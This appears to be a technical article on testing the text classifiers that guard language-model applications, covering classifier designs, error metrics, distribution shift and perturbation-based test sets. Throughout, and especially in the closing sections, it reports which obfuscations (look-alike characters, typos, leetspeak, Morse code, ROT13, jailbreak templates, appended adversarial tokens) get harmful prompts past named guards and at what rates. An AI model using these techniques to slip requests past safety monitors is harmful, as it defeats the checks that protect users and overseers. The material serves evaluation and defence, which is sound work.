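# Distribution shift and obfuscation as stress tests for the text classifiers that guard language-model applications

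## Guard classifiers and how their inputs change

A guard classifier is a model that reads the input or output of a language-model application and labels it allowed or disallowed. Vendors and researchers also call these classifiers guardrail models, detectors or monitors. A company may put one in front of its chatbot to block requests for dangerous instructions, and another behind it to block unsafe answers before the user sees them. The protected model is the language model whose inputs or outputs the classifier checks.

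Developers build a guard classifier from labelled examples and then run it on unlabelled text. A difference between the two bodies of text is called a distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of the prompts that Young made for the study. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the published prompts were in the training data. That may explain part of the gap, but the new prompts were probably also harder, because many of them presented a harmful request as business or research. There were also only 145 of them.

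### Where the classifier sits

Guard classifiers usually run directly before and directly after the protected model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the firm ran in partnership with NVIDIA, gives reasons for having both. An input guard that blocks a message saves the cost of running the protected model. An output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, though the application may have to hold text back until the check finishes.

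Agents (language models that call tools such as a web browser or a command line) take in text from many more places. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building such checks, can apply them to input, retrieved documents, dialogue, the execution of actions and output, according to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026).

The threats a guard classifier faces depend on its position. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines a jailbreak as a malicious instruction designed to override a model's safety features. Prompt injection works because an application puts untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, in the same context as its own instructions, so the model may follow instructions in that text. In a mild case, a job applicant adds a line in white type to a CV, telling a recruiting assistant to rank them first.

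Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has guards at two of these points in its "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One classifier scans file contents, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when something looks like an injection. Another checks the agent's actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent's justifications could not sway the verdict.

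How much of a conversation a classifier receives can matter as much as where it is placed. Anthropic's earlier system for guarding its chat models evaluated answers in isolation, and some disguised answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the system's separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the question. Paid attackers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system, and found 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, although a count of two is weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

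### From text to score to decision

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for detecting jailbreaks and injections. Software first splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens to compute a probability for each of two classes, benign and malicious, and the probability of the malicious class is the score. Meta reports a score of 0.001 for the message "Hello, world!" An order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The classifier takes in at most 512 tokens, so Meta recommends cutting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

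A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* describes the default, which is to choose whichever class is more probable. With two classes this amounts to a threshold of 0.5. An operator who worries more about missed attacks can lower it, and one whose users complain about blocked messages can raise it. (A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of harm; that holds only if the classifier is calibrated.)

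After the classifier's decision, the application refuses, adds a warning, or passes the text to a slower check. An attack that the classifier misses does not always cause harm. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for prompt-injection detectors, separates missed detections from harm because the protected model may not follow an injected instruction that the detector missed.

### Four designs

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a network that reads a whole text and outputs labels rather than generating text, and fine-tuning trains an existing network further on labelled examples of the task. Meta's two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than current language models typically have. Other fine-tuned encoders include ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*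 (2026) uses as an off-the-shelf reference, and PangolinGuard, which *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) cites as one of the detectors that followed the release of the newer ModernBERT encoder.

A fine-tuned language model does the same job by writing its verdict. In Meta's Llama Guard series, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, software inserts the user's prompt, and optionally the answer, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses the probability of the verdict's first token as a graded score. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and also takes images, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. Qwen (2025) built Qwen3Guard in this way from its Qwen3 models and added risk levels to the verdict. Newer releases include an NVIDIA model from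 June 2026 that covers 12 languages, listed in OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, and the 3-billion-parameter classifier in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a guard without training it for the task. In this design, called the prompted language model as judge, the developer writes an instruction that describes what to block and appends the text to be checked. Artificial Analysis did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and Anthropic does it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the actions of Claude Code. The answer is often just yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to control what is blocked through the wording of the instruction. Judges are flexible but slow and expensive, and guards in production have to meet strict limits on delay. *AdaGuard* (2026) therefore trains judges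 of about 4 billion parameters that can reason before they answer.

The activation probe avoids most of that expense. While the protected model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, the activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest version as an average over the $n$ tokens of a text:

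$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} h_j + b$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A standard function then maps $s(x)$ to a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if that value exceeds the threshold. Training such a probe takes little data by the standards of the field. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A related method needs no training and compares a new text's activations with those of stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines this method.

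The protected model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts it at roughly a millionth of the computation of a separate language-model monitor. However, only someone who can access the protected model's internals can use a probe, and each probe works only with the model it was built for.

Operators increasingly run different types of classifier in sequence. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use two thresholds on a probe that looks for cyberattack requests. Text scoring below the lower threshold passes, text scoring above the upper one counts as an attack, and only text in between goes to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues also screens every exchange with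 a probe, then sends suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a fine-tuned language model.

None of the four designs is always the most accurate. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares several guards on one task by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. A probe fitted on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.962, a general model prompted as a judge 0.912, Qwen3Guard 0.908, and WildGuard, a fine-tuned language model from the Allen Institute for AI, 0.875. But another probe, SIREN, scored only 0.697, so accuracy can vary more within a design than between designs.

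### Measuring the errors

A guard's false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Recall, the share of harmful texts caught, is one minus the false negative rate. Accuracy is a poor substitute for either error rate. In Young's tests, the Llama Guard models passed 97 to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of harmful ones. If one message in a hundred were harmful, guards with those rates would classify at least 96% of messages correctly.

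Lowering either the false positive rate or the false negative rate tends to raise the other, and Anthropic published an unusually clear example. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' coding agents. A second stage checked only the flagged actions, using the same input but with a closing instruction that asked for careful reasoning. This lowered the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false negative rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test on, so the true false negative rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

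AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one. It lets people compare models without fixing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports an AUC of 0.987 for the first version of Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the larger model of the second version. These differ by only 0.011, but when Meta set the thresholds so that each model flagged 1% of harmless texts, the older model caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer one caught 97.5%.

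### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its correct label, 1 for disallowed and 0 for allowed. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the frequency with which each text occurs together with each label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Distribution shift means that $P(x, y)$ in use differs from $P(x, y)$ in training. What goes wrong depends heavily on which factor of this distribution has changed. A harmless example is a guard that keeps a bank's assistant on topic, so that it answers banking questions and turns away everything else.

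In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The bank trained its guard on carefully typed emails, but customers now write from their phones and send messages like "hw do i freeze my card". This message is as permissible as the well-spelled version. A perfect classifier would still label it correctly, but a real one has learned how text relates to labels only where it had training examples, and it extrapolates elsewhere.

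In prior shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. For example, when school holidays begin, the share of off-topic messages rises from 1% to 5%, while the kinds of message within each class stay the same. The false negative and false positive rates do not change, because each is a proportion within one class. But an operator can trust an alarm more, because a larger share of alarms are correct.

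Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the correct label for the same text. If the bank starts to sell travel insurance, "Am I covered for lost luggage?" changes from off-topic to on-topic. Even a classifier that made no errors before would now get this question wrong, and the old labels for such questions would be wrong too. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* lists this as a drawback of fine-tuned language models, which need new data and retraining whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents fine-tuned models that avoid the problem in part by taking the developer's written policy as input for each classification, so the bank could edit a paragraph of the policy instead of retraining the model.

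In real traffic, these changes usually happen together. A new group of customers may bring new spelling, a different share of off-topic questions and a reason to rewrite the policy.

### What a change in the share of harmful texts does

Prior shift deserves a worked example, since it can ruin a guard that has not got worse in any way. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, 1% are harmful, which makes 100. The guard catches 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 95 out of 194, or 49%. In general, with a harmful share $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

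$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If only 0.1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, the guard catches an average of 9.5 of the 10 harmful messages and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 9%.

| Harmful share | Correct alarms per 10,000 messages | False alarms per 10,000 messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 4,465 | 53 | 99% |
| 7% | 665 | 93 | 88% |
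| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

The upper rows are typical of test sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), 47% of the 105,000 prompts are malicious, and Artificial Analysis reports that about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, are toxic. An ordinary application may receive a far smaller share of harmful prompts. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, the guard in the example would need a false positive rate below 0.1%, a tenfold improvement, for even half of its alarms to be correct. Developers of production systems aim for rates this low. The system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of production traffic, including correct alarms.

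### Accident, disguise and shortcuts

Obfuscation is a deliberate change to the surface of a text, such as respelling or encoding it, that leaves the content recoverable by the protected model or a person. Formally, it is often a covariate shift, since the text changes but its correct label does not. Accidental shift does not target a classifier's weak spots, but an adaptive adversary watches what gets blocked and changes the next attempt accordingly. The error rate on a fixed set of altered texts therefore gives an operator some indication of errors under accidental shift, but only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Fomin treats tests of accidental shift and obfuscation as complementary. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques help with several ordinary shifts but do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

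Disguising a prompt can also make the model's answer less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two attacks that broke up and disguised the text. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that people can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

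Much of the damage from both accidental and deliberate changes comes from classifiers' reliance on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no connection with harm. If every harmless training example comes from an archive of office emails and every malicious one from a collection of jailbreaks, a classifier can reach a near-perfect score by recognising the layout of an email. Fomin found many such features in probes for malicious prompts. Such shortcuts are likely in that evaluation because six of its 17 datasets contain only malicious texts and five only benign ones, so a feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also identifies the label. The email shortcut works as long as new texts come from the same sources, but it fails on a malicious message laid out like an office email.

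## Building a test set by altering existing text

Text from new sources can expose a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, but it usually differs from the training data in several ways at once, as Young's new prompts did, so a drop in accuracy is hard to explain. Researchers avoid this problem by altering text they already have. They start with a labelled example, called the seed item, and change it with a fixed rule or procedure, called a transformation. If the classifier's prediction changes, they can attribute that to the alteration, because the rest of the text is the same.

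### The procedure

The bank's guard from the previous section should turn away "Write a poem about my dog" and let through "How do I freeze my card?" Someone who wants to know how well it copes with typing errors could proceed as follows:

1. Collect seed items with reliable labels, some disallowed and some allowed.
2. Apply one transformation, such as swapping neighbouring letters, at several strengths: one swap per message, then two, then four.
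3. Have people confirm that each altered message still has the meaning and the label of its seed.
4. Run the classifier on the seeds and the altered items with the same threshold.
5. Compare each altered item with its own seed.

The allowed messages are harmless and serve as controls. If the guard blocks both "Wirte a peom about my dog" and "How do I freeez my crad?", it is probably reacting to the spelling.

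Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, applied most of this procedure to 15 models. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts from an existing collection, SimpleSafetyTests, as seeds and 100 safe prompts as controls. In one experiment, they used an optimisation program to find meaningless tokens that make a guard miss an unsafe prompt when added to the end of it. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 54 of the 100 unsafe prompts with one such token, 95 with two and all 100 with four. It helps to vary the strength in this way because a test with four tokens alone would not show whether a guard fails at the slightest change or only under heavy alteration.

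Guards also make mistakes on unaltered text, so their results on altered text need to be compared with their results on the seeds. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote unsafe prompts in veiled, indirect language, the number that Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed rose from 28 to 49, and the number that Llama Guard 3 8B missed rose from 1 to 32. ShieldGemma missed more of the rewritten prompts, but the rewording caused a larger increase in misses for Llama Guard.

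Even the difference between two error rates can hide changes. Suppose there are $N$ harmful seeds. Let $b$ be the number that the classifier catches in the original but misses once altered, and $c$ the number that it misses in the original but catches once altered. Then

$$\text{FNR}_{\text{altered}} - \text{FNR}_{\text{seed}} = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. If $b$ and $c$ are both 10, the false negative rate does not change at all, although the alteration reversed 20 verdicts. It is therefore worth reporting $b$ and $c$ as well as the rates.

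Testers who make several variants of each seed also have to decide what counts as a miss. Bassani and Sanchez put each of 100 seed prompts into 84 ready-made jailbreak templates that people share online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting prompts on average, but for every seed, at least one template got past it. The average describes someone who picks a template at random, while the share of seeds with at least one miss describes someone who can try them all. That share can't fall as variants are added, so it means little unless the tester also reports how many were used.

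### Where the method comes from

The procedure combines ideas from several areas of language-processing research, most of them older than today's guard classifiers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a program by its behaviour alone. Their method, CheckList, is a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or coping with typos, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples of one behaviour. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a particular way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make the program rate the message as more positive.

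Invariance tests compare a model's predictions on the original and altered text, so they need no labels and an operator can run them on real traffic. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in messages to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

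But a guard that blocks everything passes every invariance test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, which test whether a classifier's output changes when it should. Experts edit a test item slightly so that its correct label changes. For the bank, "How do I freeze my card?" could become "How do I freeze my soup?" A classifier that has learned to allow anything containing "freeze" gets the second question wrong.

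Gardner and colleagues measure contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews, a classifier built on the BERT encoder scored 93.8% on the original test items and 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. People who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on their edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. For most of the ten datasets in the study, an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand items took one person roughly a week.

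Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied both ideas in *HateCheck* to hate speech detection, a task close to that of a guard classifier. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, including misspelled ones. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower" or a message that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 89.5% of the hateful cases but correctly passed only 48.2% of the harmless ones, a weakness that a test set with only hateful text would not have revealed. For messages that quoted hate to denounce it, the figure was 15.6%.

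Most HateCheck cases come from templates with a slot for the name of a group, so the set is more purpose-built than altered from existing text. Not all of its tests carry over to every language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin script and dropped two tests of slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

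Unlike these three methods, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) used human opponents who learned from the classifier's mistakes. The researchers built a classifier for offensive language, asked people to write messages that it would get wrong, used those messages to improve it, and repeated the cycle. The messages, which a rule for altering text would hardly have produced, contained less profanity than existing datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world.

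Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the process, because items chosen to defeat one model are biased towards that model's weaknesses. Their approach suits a fair comparison of several guards, which needs items that nobody selected against any one of them. A team that wants to improve its own guard learns more from having people attack it.

### Harmless controls

Without controls, a test of altered harmful text can be misleading. The table gives some of Bassani and Sanchez's results as the number of texts flagged out of 100. "Look-alike characters" means that letters in the important words were replaced with similar-looking symbols.

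| Guard | Alteration | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Look-alike characters | 90 | 21 | 69 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | None | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | Look-alike characters | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | Morse code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | Morse code | 100 | 100 | 0 |

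Llama Guard handles look-alike characters better than Granite Guardian 3 8B when the harmless controls are counted. Granite Guardian caught all the harmful text written this way and Llama Guard caught slightly less, but Granite Guardian also flagged nearly all the controls. The last column accounts for such false alarms by subtracting the false positive rate from recall. In the two Morse code rows, one model caught every harmful message and the other caught none, but both score zero in that column because neither could tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

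An operator might block all disguised text, since few bank customers have a reason to write in Morse code. Bassani and Sanchez accept that users may have no interest in disguising safe requests, but warn that flagging everything other than well-formed English could have unintended consequences. Blocking text with accidental changes is more clearly a problem, because people often make typing errors. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 3 of the 100 safe prompts as written, and between 40 and 62 of them when each keyword contained a typo.

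A control must still be harmless after the transformation, and sometimes that is debatable. MD-Judge, a guard built by academic researchers, flagged 89% of safe requests placed inside jailbreak templates. Some of these templates may be objectionable in themselves, so the flags may not all be false positives. Bassani and Sanchez could not determine whether the guards were reacting to harmful content in the templates or had memorised the templates.

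### Whether the label survives

The method's main weakness is that it assumes an altered item keeps the label of its seed. If the alteration changes the correct label, a classifier that answers correctly is marked wrong. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, contains a review in which an attack program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The program was supposed to preserve the meaning, but it turned a negative review into a positive one, so a classifier that labels the altered review positive is correct.

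Such cases can make up a large part of the apparent failures. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed individual words in texts to make a sentiment classifier misclassify them, and succeeded in about half of their attempts. According to independent readers, only 58% of the successful alterations kept the original sentiment, so roughly two in five of the classifier's supposed errors were doubtful.

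Language models can also fail at the task by refusing to do it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts and reviewed 50 of the results by hand. About 14 to 20% were refusals, which the software had stored as paraphrases. In another set, for which a model rewrote prompts in Singlish (the English-based creole of Singapore), 20 to 30% were refusals.

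If a model refuses to paraphrase a harmful text and the refusal keeps the original's label, the test set contains harmless text labeled harmful. Suppose 17 of 100 outputs are refusals and a classifier correctly passes all of them. If it misses 5% of the other 83, it will appear to miss about 21% of the whole set, roughly four times its true rate.

Refusals seem to have affected the results less in Leong's own experiment. Leong measured how many messages a monitor needs before it detects a shift, then repeated part of the experiment without the 9.4% of paraphrases identified as refusals. The average delay fell from 38.0 to 37.8 messages for a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard 3. However, the re-run covered only two of the four classifiers, with five random repetitions each, and if the manual estimate is right, the filter missed some refusals. The experiment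 also measured delay rather than error rate, so the small change does not show that refusals are harmless in other tests.

Labels can also become wrong after the alteration is finished. Leong built 300 long texts with a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end, but the test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300, the classifiers received only the harmless text around the passage. Leong found the mistake and reports that these results measure detection of the surrounding text. A tester can catch such errors only by checking the text that reaches the classifier.

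The wording of questions for reviewers also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask people to rate how "similar" two texts are, because a reader may call two sentences similar even when they differ by one decisive word. It recommends asking directly whether the change preserved the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) checks this indirectly. If people label altered texts less accurately than the originals, a good share of the altered texts are probably invalid. It separately measures naturalness by whether readers suspect that a computer changed the text. Naturalness is important in a test of accidental shift, which should resemble what users write, but much less important for obfuscation, since an attacker does not mind if a message looks odd.

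Röttger and colleagues were unusually strict in checking HateCheck's labels. Five trained annotators labelled every case, and their agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For 22 of the 3,901 original cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total, so that the set would still cover all target groups equally.

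### People or language models as writers and judges

Handwritten variants are usually more trustworthy, but they take a lot of work to write. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their veiled prompts themselves because they found that automatic methods often changed the meaning. This is feasible for 100 prompts but hardly for 100,000. Gardner and colleagues suggest having programs make the easy alterations and experts write the edits that should change the label. Automating those edits would usually require a model that can already do the task.

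A common compromise is to have one language model write paraphrases and another, or the same one, reject those that change the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used the small model Qwen 1.5 4B for both jobs. They also tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated. If pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 count as equivalent, the judge accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs, and 108 of the 301 pairs it accepted (36%) were not equivalent.

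These figures may understate how well the judge works in use, for two reasons. First, it rarely accepted unrelated sentences, and 100 of the 108 mistakes were pairs that people had rated at least moderately similar. Second, precision depends on the mix of cases, as it does for a guard, and only about a quarter of the pairs in this test were equivalent. If four in five machine-written paraphrases were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepted would be equivalent. But the error rates might well be higher, because bad paraphrases tend to be near misses, which account for most of this judge's mistakes.

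A paraphrase that slightly changes a sentence's meaning can also change the correct safety label. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, rewriting "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised Llama Guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. They present this as instability, but the second sentence excludes fewer people than the first and could reasonably receive a different score.

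Pinneri and Louizos made the judge stricter by accepting only verdicts to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.98. Precision rose to 92%, but the judge found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. It accepted 24 pairs in all, so the 92% is uncertain. Such strictness may also distort the test set, since the surviving paraphrases are probably those closest to the original wording, which are the least likely to make a guard err. Pinneri and Louizos supplemented the machine-written material with two small sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement.

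If there is time to read only some of the altered items, the ones the classifier missed are a sensible place to start, because each will be reported as a failure. A random sample of the rest is also needed, because if a paraphrase has become harmless and the classifier still flags it, the test records a false alarm as a success.

### How many items are enough

An error rate measured on 100 items is an estimate, and the usual way to express its uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The textbook formula breaks down when there are no errors, since it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Leong uses for rates, does not have this problem. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

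$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A classifier that misses none of 100 items could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.7%. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32 veiled prompts, which gives an interval of about 24% to 42%, and one unaltered prompt, which gives an interval that ends at 5.4%. The first interval is wide but lies far above the second. A hundred items are therefore enough to reveal a large weakness, but not to establish a low error rate. Even with no misses, it takes 381 items to bring the upper limit below 1%, and more than 3,800 to bring it below 0.1%.

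The sample size used to calculate a confidence interval should be the number of seeds. Bassani and Sanchez used 84 templates to turn 100 unsafe prompts into 8,400 test items, but the 84 versions of each prompt are not independent evidence. Using 8,400 as the sample size would make the interval far too narrow. HateCheck has a similar limitation, because about nine in ten of its original 3,901 cases came from 460 templates. A confidence interval also doesn't account for badly chosen seeds. SimpleSafetyTests contains blatant requests, and Bassani and Sanchez expect guards to do worse on subtler ones.

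### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A guard that catches a harmful request but misses a validly altered version has a weakness, however well it does on other items. Passing the test shows only that the guard handled the items in it. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power" and point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation. Röttger and colleagues, and Bassani and Sanchez, give the same warning about their own results.

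Bassani and Sanchez also tested Granite Guardian 3 2B on DeepInception, a published attack that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. The guard flagged all 100 unsafe prompts in each of the attack's five templates, but it also flagged every safe prompt in the same templates, so they suspected that its training data included the attack. They then reworded the templates but kept their logic. For 98 of the 100 unsafe prompts, at least one reworded version got past the guard.

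## Altered characters and encodings

Guard classifiers often fail on text that people can still read despite typing errors, stray spaces or letters from other alphabets. These failures come largely from how the text is preprocessed.

### How a word becomes tokens

The tokeniser is the program that splits a message into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The classifier receives only the numbers. Nothing in the number for "freeze" shows that "freeez" is nearly the same word, so the classifier has to learn such connections from examples.

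Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single characters and runs a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text. The program joins that pair into a new piece and repeats the process thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, while unusual strings stay in fragments. Suppose a toy tokeniser has learned five joins, in this order: f + r, e + e, z + e, fr + ee, free + ze. It applies them in the same order to every new word, with these results:

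| What the customer typed | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| freeze | freeze | 1 |
| freeez (two letters swapped) | free, e, z | 3 |
| fre eze (a space inserted) | fr, e, e, ze | 4 |
| freeze, with a Cyrillic letter for the first e | fr, Cyrillic letter, e, ze | 4 |

The Cyrillic letter in the last row looks the same as a Latin e in most fonts. But Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the two letters different numbers, so to a tokeniser they are as different as e and q. Real tokenisers have many more joins, but alterations break up words in the same way. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a study of keyword detection in speech, gives the example "the bridge is closed". Putting look-alikes in 13 positions barely changes how the phrase looks but produces a different sequence of tokens. The new sequence is usually longer too, as *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) notes in connection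 with detectors of AI-written text.

Altered characters can split words into unfamiliar fragments, which may be of little use to a classifier trained on the usual tokens. Changing a few characters can be enough to evade detection. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test in which look-alikes replaced characters in AI-written texts that a detector built on the RoBERTa encoder had caught every time. With 5% of characters replaced, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts got past the detector. With 20% replaced, 41% did, and replacing more made no further difference. The detector identifies machine authorship rather than harm, but it processes tokens the same way as an encoder used as a guard.

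### Messages in code

An encoding changes the whole message. Morse code turns letters into dots and dashes, and ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The encoded text contains hardly any familiar tokens, so a classifier that relies on the usual wording of harmful requests cannot recognise them.

The protected model may understand an encoded request that the guard fails to recognise. Large language models are trained on text that includes explanations and examples of common codes. They can also write out the decoded message before answering it, whereas many guards give a verdict in a single step. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes this mismatch between guard and model as a critical security flaw.

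Gaps in training probably contribute to these failures. Bassani and Sanchez point out that most available guards were trained on datasets derived from the same collection of conversations, which is unlikely to contain ciphers. But specialised training can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model they prompted to act as a judge, missed all 100 unsafe prompts in Morse code and all 100 in ROT13. A model of that size may be too weak to decode the text, or unable to decode it and give an immediate verdict at the same time.

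### What 15 guards missed

Bassani and Sanchez's study of 15 models, which uses 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, is still one of the most detailed measurements of these effects. It covers typos, camouflaged keywords, ciphers, and veiled wording (a form of paraphrase).

For the typos, a program picked out the keywords in each prompt and introduced one error into each. It deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters, or mixed these errors, and it took any new letters from neighbouring keys on a US keyboard. The camouflage also changed only keywords, in six ways: removing the vowels, putting full stops or spaces between the letters, splitting the word in two, reversing the order of two syllables, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking symbols. The ciphers were ROT13, Morse code and a list of the letters' Unicode numbers.

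Llama Guard 3 8B is a useful reference point because it accounted for 56% of all downloads of guard models from the Hugging Face platform as of February 2025. It missed 1% of the unaltered unsafe prompts. When Bassani and Sanchez chose the most damaging kind of typo for each prompt, it missed 20%. With the most damaging camouflage it missed 32% according to their table, though their text gives 30%. (The lower number may be a slip, since it is the table's entry for the neighbouring model.)

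Most of the other guards did worse. Excluding IBM's four Granite Guardian models, the other ten missed 24% to 56% of prompts under the worst typo and 30% to 69% under the worst camouflage, although some had already missed more than a quarter of the unaltered prompts.

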